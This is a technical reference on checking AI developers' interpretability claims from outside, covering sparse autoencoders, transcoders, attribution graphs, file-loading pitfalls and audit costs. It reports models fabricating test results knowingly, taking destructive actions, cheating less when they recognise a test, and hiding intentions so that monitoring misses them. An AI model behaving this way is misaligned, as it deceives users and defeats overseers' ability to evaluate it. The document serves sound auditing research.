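# Checking AI Labs' Interpretability Claims from Outside: Shared File Formats and Third-Party Access

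## Interpretability claims and what it means to check them from outside

Interpretability research studies which concepts a trained AI model's internal numbers stand for and how the model gets from those numbers to an answer. A language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights and nobody writes them by hand, so even the developer does not know in advance how the finished model works. Developers have mostly judged the safety of their models by giving them tasks and looking at the results, but some now add evidence from inside the model. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions on a user's behalf, and that interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive".

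An interpretability claim is a statement about what happens inside a model, offered as evidence about its behaviour or safety. Such claims mostly appear in system cards, the long documents in which developers report their tests of a new model. Developers have good reason to make them, because a sufficiently capable model that recognises a test could behave well only while the test lasts. But the developer usually keeps the weights, the tools and the numbers recorded from inside the model, so outsiders have only the system card to go on.

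### A claim about invented test results

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 contains a good example. In a chat session with no tools for running code, the model rewrote the computer opponent of a browser game and offered two candidate strategies. Its reply included testing notes in which it claimed that the second version "wins decisively" in its runs, though it had not run either version. An automated investigator, itself a Claude model, examined the internal state at those words with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns a model's internal numbers into an English description. One description read "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". Anthropic concluded that the model was aware it was presenting false results, which would make the claim closer to a lie than a mistake.

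A sceptic can check part of this claim today without special tools. Claude Fable 5.1, the generally available version, has the same weights as Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards, so anyone can set up similar sessions and count how often the model invents results. This would test whether the model fabricates results but not whether it is aware of doing so, because a model that had merely learned that testing notes usually end with a winner could write the same sentence. To distinguish between these explanations, the sceptic needs the model's internal activations at those words and a tool fitted to this particular model.

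The tool is publicly available, but for other models. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, released their training code and finished autoencoders for popular open-weight models. Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) lets visitors try the method in a browser on a Llama model and a Gemma model. Also, all the internal evidence in that part of the system card came from an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1, so even a perfect test of the released model would examine a somewhat different model from the one that produced the evidence.

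Invited evaluators get more access than the public does, but not necessarily access to a model's internal state. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days through an API (a connection that takes prompts and returns outputs) and could see the model's written reasoning. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) again worked from API access and some company information, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. This arrangement makes sense for METR's purpose, which was to assess how well the models do AI research, but it would not have let anyone reread the model's internal state from the browser-game session.

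### What the tools compute

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it carries a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads that list and adds to it using attention, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time. The numbers these components produce while the model processes a text are its activations. Activations change from one prompt to the next while the model's weights stay the same, so a claim about a particular reply is always a claim about activations.

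A single number in the list usually does not stand for one concept. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) give the usual explanation, superposition, in *Circuit Tracing*. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space of activations (particular mixtures of the numbers) that they take to stand for a concept.

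A sparse autoencoder, or dictionary, is a small separate network that finds candidate features. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give its basic form in three lines:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

Here $x$ is the activation, a list of numbers taken from one place in the model. The encoder, with weights $W_E$ and offsets $b_E$, turns it into a much longer list $h$, with one entry per feature. ReLU replaces every negative entry with zero. The decoder, with weights $W_D$ and offsets $b_D$, rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x}$. Each column of $W_D$ is one feature's direction, so $\hat{x}$ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by how active its feature is, plus the offsets $b_D$. Training minimises the loss $\mathcal{L}$. Its first term is the squared distance between the original and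 rebuilt activations, and its second is the total activity of all features, multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. Training also holds the columns of $W_D$ at a standard length, since otherwise it could reduce the second term just by shrinking $h$ and enlarging $W_D$ to match.

Nothing in that loss mentions meaning. The hope is that a short list of active features will also be a readable one, and often it is. But Karvonen and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with a single active feature at a time could in theory copy every activation perfectly and teach nobody anything. A dictionary is also tied to where it came from. Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder* page gives each one an identifier that names its model and layer, because currently each dictionary fits only one layer of one model. (How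 the files store all this is a matter of its own.)

A dictionary shows what is present at one point in the model. It does not show how the model got there. A transcoder keeps the same encoder and decoder but changes the target: it reads the input $x$ of an MLP and tries to predict that MLP's output $y$, so the first term of the loss becomes $\|y - \hat{y}\|_2^2$. The features now stand in for a step of the computation. In the cross-layer transcoder of Ameisen and colleagues, a feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer's MLP output and to those of all later layers:

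$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell})$$

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The superscript $\ell$ is the layer number, $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at that layer, $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ is the layer's encoder, and $a^{\ell}$ lists the layer's feature activations. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero. $W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ is the decoder through which features at layer $\ell'$ write to layer $\ell$, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the resulting estimate of layer $\ell$'s MLP output. The training loss is the sum of the squared errors over all layers plus a sparsity penalty that levels off for features that are already strongly active.

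With all the MLPs swapped for transcoder features, the result is a "replacement model", which researchers can study in place of the original. It is a rough substitute. The largest one that Ameisen and colleagues built for an 18-layer test model agreed with the original on the most likely next token for half of a varied set of prompts. (They had kept only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence, so the easy cases were already out.)

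For a single prompt they can do better. They take the transcoders' errors on that prompt and add them back in as fixed corrections. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, and the scaling factors that the model uses to normalise its activations. The corrected copy then reproduces the original's activations and outputs on that prompt exactly, and nearly everything between one feature and the next is simple multiplication and addition. An attribution graph is a map of this copy. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the possible output tokens and the error corrections. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

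$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the effective weight, the amount by which the target's input rises for each unit of source activity. To take invented numbers, a source with activity 4 and an effective weight of 0.5 contributes 2 to the target's input. The effective weight comes from multiplying three things and summing over the layers that the source writes to:

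$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$$

$\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers of the source and target. $W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$ is the direction the source writes at layer $\ell$, and the $T$ turns that column into a row so it can be multiplied. $W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$ is the direction the target responds to. $J_{\ell \to \ell_t}$ is a table of sensitivities linking the source's token position at layer $\ell$ to the target's position at layer $\ell_t$. It includes only the paths through frozen attention and the residual stream. The sum of all the edges into a feature is that feature's input before the threshold.

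Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues traced how their model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows a path from each of the three words that supply a letter, while the word "National" has hardly any influence. They suspect that "National" mainly directs attention, an effect the graph leaves out.

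The natural language autoencoder in the browser-game case is structured like a dictionary, but with English text in place of the list of features. One copy of the model turns an activation into text, another turns the text back into an activation, and training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this does not explicitly reward faithful explanations. But they found that the explanations became more informative during training, and they supported their case studies with independent methods.

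### Five kinds of claim

The most modest claim anyone makes with these tools is that a feature exists. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party digest of Anthropic's analyses of Claude Mythos Preview, lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". These labels can be wrong. The guilt label fails if the feature also fires on texts that have nothing to do with guilt, or doesn't fire on texts that are full of it. Karvonen and colleagues automate the test by having a language model describe the feature from some examples, then predict which new passages will activate it. Failures to fire are easy to miss. A feature for "starts with S" may fire on 95 percent of such words and skip an arbitrary 5 percent because other features fire on them instead, and a list of its strongest examples wouldn't show the gap.

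A bolder claim is that something inside the model causes a behaviour. In its card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic scores transcripts for evaluation awareness, which it defines as internally treating the situation as a test and letting "that awareness shape a substantive choice" (quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). The word "shape" makes this a causal claim. A readout can show that the state was present when the model made its choice, but not that it affected the choice. Removing the state from the activations, a form of steering, would refute the claim if the model still made the same choice. A clean intervention also leaves unrelated facts and behaviours unchanged. In one of the tests that Karvonen and colleagues use, the experimenter edits features so that the model places Paris in Japan, and then checks that it still says French is spoken in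 Paris.

Outsiders can also test causes by changing the prompt. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 percent to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 percent to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It is decent evidence that being told about a test changes what Fable 5.2 does, but no prompt can establish whether the change runs through the internal state that Anthropic's investigator reads.

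A lab may also claim that a circuit, a chain of interacting features, explains an output. Checking this claim requires disturbing both the copy and the model and comparing how they react. A match between their undisturbed outputs is not evidence, because the error corrections guarantee it. If the graph gives a feature a large part in producing "DAG" but suppressing that feature in the real model changes nothing, the explanation is wrong. Ameisen and colleagues ran such experiments and found broad agreement with their graphs, with some deviations. A claim about a circuit can also be too broad. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen, in their part of a joint review by researchers from five organisations, compare an attribution graph to an execution trace: it can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it adds in general. If a lab presents one graph as the model's method of addition, testing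 a second sum could refute the claim.

Other claims are rates. According to cheema, 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher out of 10 for evaluation awareness, against 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. An investigator model with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge model assigns the score. A different result from the same transcripts and scoring rule would refute the figure as a measurement. But the figure doesn't show how often the pipeline is right. Checking that requires cases where the truth is known independently, and a count of both false alarms and misses. The choice of transcripts matters at least as much, because the rate can differ widely between types of transcript. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, as Noqta reports, the autoencoder flagged unspoken awareness of being tested in about 16 percent of destructive coding tasks and 26 percent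 of coding benchmark prompts, but in under 1 percent of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

The last claim is that the developer looked and found nothing worrying. Anthropic listed the browser-game case and nine other patterns, and judged that none indicated significant misalignment concerns. Its *Risk Report* (2026) goes further and argues that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" in the models it covers.

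One good counterexample would refute a claim of absence, but it is harder to know what to conclude when a search finds none. Every other kind of claim concerns something specific that a checker can examine: a feature, a graph or a set of transcripts. A claim of absence also covers everything nobody examined, so its worth depends on how likely the search was to find a problem that was really there. That likelihood can be low. Noqta reports that on a benchmark built around a deliberately misaligned model, AI investigators with natural language autoencoders identified the hidden motive 12 to 15 percent of the time, against under 3 percent for the baselines. That is a real improvement, but at least 85 percent of attempts still missed a motive that was there.

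Let $p$ be the probability of a hidden problem before the search and $s$ the chance that the search finds a problem that exists. If there are no false alarms, the probability that remains after a clean result is

$$\frac{p(1-s)}{1-ps}$$

A search with $s = 0.15$ lowers the figure from 10 percent to about 8.6 percent, while one with $s = 0.9$ would lower it to 1.1 percent. Repeating the same weak search helps less than one would think, because if it missed a problem the first time, the reason probably still applies.

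Anthropic's argument does not rest on one tool alone. The *Risk Report* also draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training and the models' particular training. It lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. However, the search behind the Mythos 5.1 patterns used only transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning. A model that hid its intentions well would produce transcripts that nobody flagged, so the search would miss them however good the autoencoder was.

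### Four grades of checking

"Checking" can mean anything from opening a file to repeating a year of research. The four grades below are a working division made for this reference, not taken from the literature.

1. Inspecting the published file. The checker opens what the developer released, a dictionary or a graph, say, and looks at whether it is complete and consistent with the text around it.
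2. Recomputing the same numbers. The checker runs the developer's procedure on the developer's inputs and compares the results.
3. Testing the same model with one's own tools and prompts. The checker decides what to measure and on which texts.
4. Repeating the study on another model.

A developer can pass inspection and still have made an arithmetical mistake, which is what recomputation is for. Take "loss recovered", a common score for dictionaries. Karvonen and colleagues define it as

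$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{orig} - H_0}$$

where $H_{orig}$ is the model's error in predicting the next token, $H^*$ is its error when the dictionary's copy replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is its error when zeros replace it. With invented values of 2.0, 2.2 and 10 the score is 0.975. The dictionary file alone cannot yield any of the three errors. Someone has to run the model, or persuade the developer to run it. And an exact match shows only that the developer calculated correctly. If the inputs were a flattering choice, the recomputed number will flatter too.

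Sceptics usually have in mind the grade of checking in which outsiders test a claim with their own tools and prompts. This grade also requires the most from the developer. For the browser-game claim, outsiders would read activations from new sessions, some with real test runs and some with invented ones, and see whether an independent detector separates them. They would also have to use the right snapshot. The access they need depends on the claim, and ranges from inputs and outputs alone to the model's weights.

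Repeating a study elsewhere is often the most available grade in practice, though it looks like the most demanding, because it needs only a decent description of the method from the developer. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced a free library that draws attribution graphs for open-weights models and lets users test them by changing feature values. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have since rebuilt the method and reproduced many of the original findings, though the mechanisms in small models were often less exciting than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Such results raise confidence in the method but are very little evidence of whether one particular Claude snapshot represented its test results as invented. A method that works on Gemma can still mislead on Mythos, and a failure on Gemma would not prove the Mythos claim false.

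An outsider with doubts about Mythos 5.1 can read the card, probe the released model's behaviour and try the autoencoder on another model. Going further takes files that ordinary tools can load and some way of running the model those files describe, though both may not be strictly necessary. A patient engineer with full access could work around a badly documented file, and a prompt may be enough to check a few claims about behaviour. Even having both may not be enough, especially for checking a claim that there was nothing to find.

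## Loading a lab's dictionaries and transcoders correctly

A dictionary usually arrives as two files. One holds the weights, and the other, a short text file, holds the configuration: the settings a program needs in order to use those weights. A typical example comes from dams2005, in *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders*. Each folder there has a `cfg.json` with the settings and an `sae_weights.safetensors` with the encoder, decoder and offsets. (Safetensors is a format for named arrays of numbers. It cannot carry executable code, which is a comfort when opening a stranger's file.)

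A dictionary loaded with the wrong settings still produces output, because the software multiplies whatever activations it receives by the encoder weights and stops with an error only if the sizes don't match. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 2,304 numbers per token in its residual stream at every layer. A dictionary for layer 12 therefore runs without an error on layer 11, or on the chat version of the same model, and returns a list of active features that looks much like a correct one.

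### How the layouts differ

The nearest thing to a common format comes from SAELens, an open-source library for training and loading dictionaries. SAELens' *Usage Guide* shows that a loaded dictionary comes with its input size, the number of features, the model's name, the context length (how many tokens the model processed at a time) and the hook point. A hook point is a named place in the model where a program can read activations, such as `blocks.12.hook_resid_post` for the residual stream after block 12. Other libraries name these places differently, so some SAELens files include a second name for use with Hugging Face's code.

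Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, a large open collection of dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models, keeps much of this information in folder names. In the repository *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, for example, the folder `layer_20/width_16k/average_l0_71` holds a dictionary for layer 20 with about 16,000 features, of which an average of 71 are active per token. The repository's name gives the model ("2b-pt", the 2B base model) and the site ("res", the residual stream). This information can be lost if someone copies the weights into a folder with another name. Gemma Scope 2, the successor for the Gemma 3 models, also sorts its files into folders by site and type, but puts a `config.json` beside each dictionary's weights.

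EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has its own library, now called sparsify. To load a dictionary, the user gives the name of a repository and a hook point such as `layers.10`. The library supports only TopK dictionaries, which keep the $K$ largest feature values for each token and set the rest to zero. OpenMOSS's Language-Model-SAEs is a separate codebase, as is dictionary_learning, the library Karvonen and colleagues used for SAEBench.

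SAELens handles this variety with loaders, small programs that each translate one outside file layout. A loader finds the files, interprets the other group's settings and returns everything under SAELens's own names. The same `encode` and `decode` commands then work on every dictionary. Anyone with an unsupported file can write a new loader, for Hugging Face or a local disk, and contribute it to the library. Sharing loaders saves a lot of duplicated work, but a mistake in one affects everyone who uses it.

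SAELens version 6 removed several settings, including the layer number (the hook point already contains it) and the separate choice of activation function. Each architecture now has its own class with its own options. Old loading commands still work but produce a warning. An auditor should record which SAELens version produced each result, since an older tutorial or configuration file may rely on settings that no longer exist.

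Even a lab's own instructions can be wrong. The page for Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, which covers the 4B chat model, says its residual-stream folder was trained on `gemma-v3-270m-pt`, a much smaller base model. Its sample code tries to load layer 12 from that folder. But *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) lists layers 9, 17, 22 and 29 for the 4B model and layer 12 for the 270M one, so the text was probably copied from the smaller model's page. The sample code also calls the release `gemma-scope-2-4b-it-resid_post`, while SAELens's guide calls it `gemma-scope-2-4b-it-res`. A missing layer or release is a minor problem because it causes an error at once. A wrong model name is worse, at least where two models have activations of the same size, because the code may run without an error.

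### Settings that have to be right

| Setting | Where to find it | What a wrong value does |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | SAELens: `model_name`. Gemma Scope and EleutherAI: repository name | The dictionary reads a related model with different activations |
| Layer and hook point | SAELens: `hook_name`. Gemma Scope: repository and folder names. EleutherAI: `hookpoint` | The dictionary reads the wrong place |
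| Activation function and threshold | SAELens: the class for each architecture. Gemma Scope: JumpReLU throughout. EleutherAI: TopK throughout | Too many or too few features fire |
| Input scaling | SAELens: `normalize_activations`. Gemma Scope and SAEBench: already in the weights | Features miss their thresholds, or pass them too easily |
| Treatment of the first token | Gemma Scope and SAEBench: the papers | A few extreme values distort the averages |
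| Training data | SAELens: `dataset_path` in the training settings. Gemma Scope and SAEBench: the papers | The auditor tests the dictionary on unfamiliar text |
| Context length | SAELens: `context_size`. SAEBench: the paper | Later tokens in a long text are unfamiliar |

The software that runs a model may alter it, so having the right model is not quite enough. TransformerLens, a popular library for reading a model's internals, processes a model by default while loading it, which changes the activations. Most dictionaries are trained on activations from the unprocessed model, so the SAELens guide recommends a loading command that skips the processing.

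Public listings can be confusing about a dictionary's activation function. Neuronpedia's entry for one Gemma Scope dictionary, *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, gives the architecture as "jumprelu" and the activation function as "relu". Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gemma Scope* that every feature has its own learned threshold. Someone who followed the "relu" entry would let through all the values between zero and the threshold, and features would fire on texts where they should not. The same entry lists a public dataset, the Pile, although Lieberum and colleagues trained on text of the kind used for Gemma 1. Perhaps Neuronpedia means the text it used for its own displays.

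The first token needs care because most language models receive a special marker at the start of every text. Lieberum and colleagues collected no activations from start, end or padding markers, so their dictionaries were never trained to reconstruct them. Karvonen and colleagues exclude these positions from all their evaluations for this reason. If the squared error at the start marker were 1,000 times the usual error (an invented figure), including that one position in a 128-token passage would raise the average error almost ninefold. The SAELens guide is inconsistent on this point. When counting active features, one of its examples skips the first position and another includes it.

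A dictionary's training data and context length affect how far to trust it, though they don't prevent anyone from using it. For the chat models in Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues started from the base-model dictionaries and trained them further on the chat models' own replies to public collections of user prompts. This is a sensible step, and an auditor examining a lab's claim about long coding sessions would want to know whether the lab also trained its dictionaries on such sessions.

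Transcoders need two hook points, one for the input and one for the output they predict. McDougall and colleagues read the input just after the normalisation step that precedes the MLP, and predict the MLP's output. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B that instead rebuild the residual stream after the MLP's computation. Taken literally, that target includes everything already in the stream before the MLP, so an auditor who substituted the transcoder's output for the MLP's would count those contents twice.

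Some transcoders also contain an extra part. The skip transcoders in Gemma Scope 2 compute

$$\hat{y} = W_{dec} f + b_{dec} + W_{skip}\, x$$

where $x$ is the input, $f$ the list of feature values and $W_{skip}$ a matrix that carries the input straight to the output. The matrix takes over the parts of the MLP's work that need no features. A loader that ignores it will still return a plausible output with a whole term missing. Gemma Scope 2 contains transcoders with and without this part, so the auditor has to know which one is on the disk.

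A cross-layer transcoder has many more pieces, with one encoder per layer and one decoder for each pair of source and destination layers. *decode clt*, a library for training them, gives 12 encoders and 78 decoders for the 12-layer GPT-2 small, since $12 \times 13 / 2 = 78$. That total includes a decoder from each layer to its own MLP output. A file with 66 decoders either follows a different convention, in which features write only to later layers, or is missing twelve decoders. The tools also need to support the transcoder's activation function. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) reports that support for TopK had to be added to the circuit-tracer library before it could load a set of transcoders from Meta.

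### Scaling, and a fault with no error message

Activations vary in size by orders of magnitude between layers, which makes training awkward. Lieberum and colleagues therefore divided all activations from one site by a fixed number $c$, chosen so that their average squared length was one. After training they adjusted the weights so that nobody else would need to do the division. The adjustment is possible because of a simple identity:

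$$\text{JumpReLU}_{\theta}\left(W_E \frac{x}{c} + b_E\right) = \frac{1}{c}\,\text{JumpReLU}_{c\theta}\left(W_E\, x + c\, b_E\right)$$

Here $x$ is the raw activation, $\theta$ is the threshold, and $W_E$ and $b_E$ are the encoder's weights and offsets. Multiplying the thresholds and encoder offsets by $c$ has the same effect as dividing the input by $c$, except that the feature values are $c$ times larger. These larger values correctly rebuild the raw activation if the decoder's offsets are also multiplied by $c$. Karvonen and colleagues likewise moved the scaling into the weights.

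A similar choice is whether to subtract the decoder's offsets $b_D$ from the activation before encoding it. Gemma Scope does this during training, but its finished files already include the subtraction, with $b_E$ replaced by $b_E - W_E b_D$. In SAELens, `apply_b_dec_to_input` controls this step, and switching it on for a file that already includes the subtraction would subtract the offsets twice.

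Suppose a lab's dictionary expects activations multiplied by four, but the loading code omits this step. A feature with zero offset and a threshold of 2.0 might have an encoder value of 3.0 when scaled correctly, so it should fire. Without the scaling, its value is 0.75, so it doesn't fire, and no error message appears. If the feature represented deception, the auditor would report that the model showed no sign of it.

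The table shows how the fault would affect measurements for a dictionary with four such features, whose directions have length one and are at right angles to each other. The activation is a sum of these directions with the strengths in the first row. The last row is the squared error divided by the squared length of the input.

| | Correct scaling | Scaling omitted | Scaling applied twice |
|---|---|---|---|
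| Encoder values | 12, 3, 2.4, 1 | 3, 0.75, 0.6, 0.25 | 48, 12, 9.6, 4 |
| Active features | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Squared error | 1.0 | 0.985 | 0 |
| Share of input not rebuilt | 0.6% | 9.9% | 0% |

When the loader omits the scaling, the number of active features drops from three to one, and the share of the input left unreconstructed rises about sixteenfold. But the plain squared error falls slightly, because the input is smaller. The sample code in the SAELens guide prints the plain squared error, which would not reveal this fault. The usual remedy is to report the fraction of variance unexplained, which divides the squared error by the squared error from always guessing the average activation.

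Scaling twice is harder to detect from the reconstruction error, because the error falls. The number of active features is a better sign. It rises by one in this example, and would probably rise a lot in a real dictionary with thousands of features close to their thresholds. Neither measurement is reliable alone, and the count is nearly useless for a TopK dictionary, where it is about $K$ whatever the scaling.

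### Checks to run first

A few cheap checks catch most of these faults. It makes sense to run them before looking at any individual feature.

1. Compare the sizes. SAELens' *Training SAEs* notes that the dictionary's input size must match the activations at the hook point. For transcoders, also count the encoders and decoders and look for a skip matrix.
2. Load the model without extra processing and run some ordinary text through it. Keep the start marker in the text if the lab did, but leave it out of the averages.
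3. Compare the average number of active features with the lab's figure. A Gemma Scope folder with `average_l0_71` in its name should give something near 71 on similar text. A result of 10 or 700 means that a setting is wrong.
4. Calculate the fraction of variance unexplained, then repeat the calculation on the neighbouring layers and on the base or chat version of the model. The error should normally be lowest at the place the lab named.
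5. Measure the prediction losses that go into the loss-recovered score.

The last check can sometimes be made against published values. Neuronpedia's entry for the layer-12 dictionary of Gemma 2 2B gives a prediction loss of 2.94 for the untouched model, 3.05 with the dictionary in place and 12.44 with the activation removed. The loss-recovered score is then $(3.05 - 12.44)/(2.94 - 12.44)$, or 0.99. Comparing the losses is better than comparing the scores, because a faulty load that pushed the loss up to 3.5 would increase it about five times as much as the correct dictionary does, yet would still score 0.94.

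The text has to match as well. Karvonen and colleagues measured these losses on 128-token passages from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Lieberum and colleagues used 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens from text similar to Gemma's training data. One dictionary can therefore have two different but equally correct loss values. A lab could spare auditors most of this work by including a short test passage and the feature values it should produce.

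### Why the lab's own files matter

If a lab's files are easy to misuse, an outsider might prefer to train a new dictionary, which is realistic for a small model. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, trained a cross-layer transcoder with 65,536 features per layer for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model in 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. By a rough count, the transcoder has 20 billion parameters, about twenty times as many as the Llama model.

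Storage is a problem even at this scale. Shabalin, Piotrowski and colleagues, in the joint review that Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath open, put the cost of caching 1 billion tokens of activations from all layers of a 1-billion-parameter Llama at over 130 terabytes. The figure is easy to reproduce. The model has 16 layers with 2,048 numbers per token, a transcoder needs both the input and the output of each MLP, and each number takes two bytes:

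$$16 \times 2{,}048 \times 2 \times 2 \times 10^9 \approx 131 \text{ terabytes}$$

Draye and colleagues report about 20 terabytes for 300 million tokens, which is half as much per token, so they may have stored or counted something differently. Compression reduced their cache to about 4 terabytes, but rounding the activations to eight bits introduced an error of 12.5 percent.

One can also avoid storing the activations. *Llama Scope* (2024), which covers OpenMOSS's dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, notes that activations take 8,000 bytes per token, compared with two bytes for the text. The team therefore generated activations as needed and kept them in a buffer, which it refilled whenever training had used half. Shabalin and colleagues found that even skipping the shuffling, the usual reason for a large cache, made little difference to the finished transcoder. But someone still has to run the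 model over all that text and read its activations. Lieberum and colleagues found that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was at least ten times cheaper than generating them again.

Whole collections take far more computing power and storage. The original Gemma Scope used over 20 percent as much computing power as training GPT-3, and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the announcement of the newer release, reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and over 1 trillion trained parameters. The release covers models with up to 27 billion parameters.

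No frontier lab publishes the dimensions of its best models, so any figure for them is an estimate. We assume a model with 100 layers, 16,384 numbers per token in its residual stream, and a transcoder with about a million features for each layer.

- Caching MLP inputs and outputs would take about 6.6 petabytes per billion tokens, or 52 petabytes for the 8 billion tokens that many Gemma Scope dictionaries used.
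- The transcoders would have about 3.4 trillion parameters in total.
- At six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, training on 8 billion tokens would take about $1.6 \times 10^{23}$ operations. A GPU that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second would need about 115,000 hours, so 1,000 of them would need five days.

The true cost could easily be several times higher or lower than this estimate, which leaves out failed runs and the cost of running the model. A dictionary for a single layer would need only about a hundredth as much training.

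A government institute could afford 115,000 GPU-hours, but it could not buy the frontier model's activations, because only the lab can supply them or the weights that produce them. A new dictionary also would not be the one the lab's claim refers to. Two dictionaries trained on the same activations from different random starting points can differ in their features, so an outsider who found no "deception" feature would not have refuted a lab that did. Sending the original dictionary is much easier. The 16,000-feature dictionary for one layer of Gemma 2 2B is a file of about 300 megabytes, while the activations used to train it filled roughly 37 terabytes.

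### Comparing hundreds of dictionaries

SAEBench can run eight evaluations on many dictionaries with a single script because the dictionaries all work with the same code. Karvonen and colleagues ran all eight on over 200 dictionaries they had trained on two small models, and on a number of Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries. Their own dictionaries cover seven architectures, three sizes and six levels of sparsity, and were all trained on identical data in the same order. The full set of evaluations takes under two hours for a 16,000-feature dictionary on one consumer graphics card, after some initial set-up.

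Four of the evaluations are measures that came up earlier: sparsity against loss recovered, the automated test of feature descriptions, the Paris-in-Japan editing test, and the count of features that skip some of their cases. The others are more practical:

- Sparse probing tests how well the single best feature, or the best few, can detect a known concept such as the sentiment of a review.
- Unlearning suppresses features linked to dangerous biology and checks that the model forgets that subject and nothing else.
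- Spurious correlation removal takes a classifier that has confused profession with gender and tries to repair it by deleting the gender features.
- Targeted probe perturbation deletes the features for one class and checks that detectors for the other classes still work.

The best-known result is that Matryoshka dictionaries, which learn broad and narrow concepts together in nested groups of features, came out best on five of the eight evaluations at the usual levels of sparsity. Their advantage grew with the size of the dictionary. They did slightly worse than their competitors on the traditional comparison of sparsity and reconstruction, so a lab that published only a reconstruction score would make its Matryoshka dictionary look mediocre. The advantage may not hold for every model, since it disappeared on the correlation-removal test for Pythia-160M, the smaller of the two models. The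 researchers attribute this to Pythia-160M representing the concepts involved poorly.

In SAEBench's first release, ordinary ReLU dictionaries seemed to suffer less than others from features that skip cases they should fire on. After improving the training method, Karvonen and colleagues found that ReLU dictionaries were the worst on this measure. They believe many features in the original dictionaries were dead, meaning they never fired. Those dictionaries had all loaded correctly, so no loader could have caught the problem. But the shared set-up made it easy to train new dictionaries, rerun the tests and correct the result within a few months.

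SAEBench is not a clean test of the value of a common loader, because its team trained most of the dictionaries and controlled their settings. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) is a harder case because it uses transcoders from four other groups alongside newly trained ones, on eleven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Licensing was also an obstacle, separate from file formats. According to the paper's list of materials, three of the four outside collections had open licences, but the researchers needed the author's permission to use the cross-layer transcoders.

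## Reading an attribution graph file and rebuilding the graph

Outsiders usually receive an attribution graph as a single JSON file, which is text organized into named fields and lists. Anyone can open it in a viewer, but checking the numbers requires regenerating the graph with the same model, transcoders and several settings. A file can be valid without naming most of these.

The closest thing to a common format comes from Neuronpedia, a public site that stores interpretability files and displays them in a browser. In June 2025 it published a schema, a machine-readable list of the fields a graph file must have. Lin (2025) explains in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that the schema follows Anthropic's original data formats and that researchers can upload graphs from any model or program. EleutherAI and the interpretability company Goodfire had already done so.

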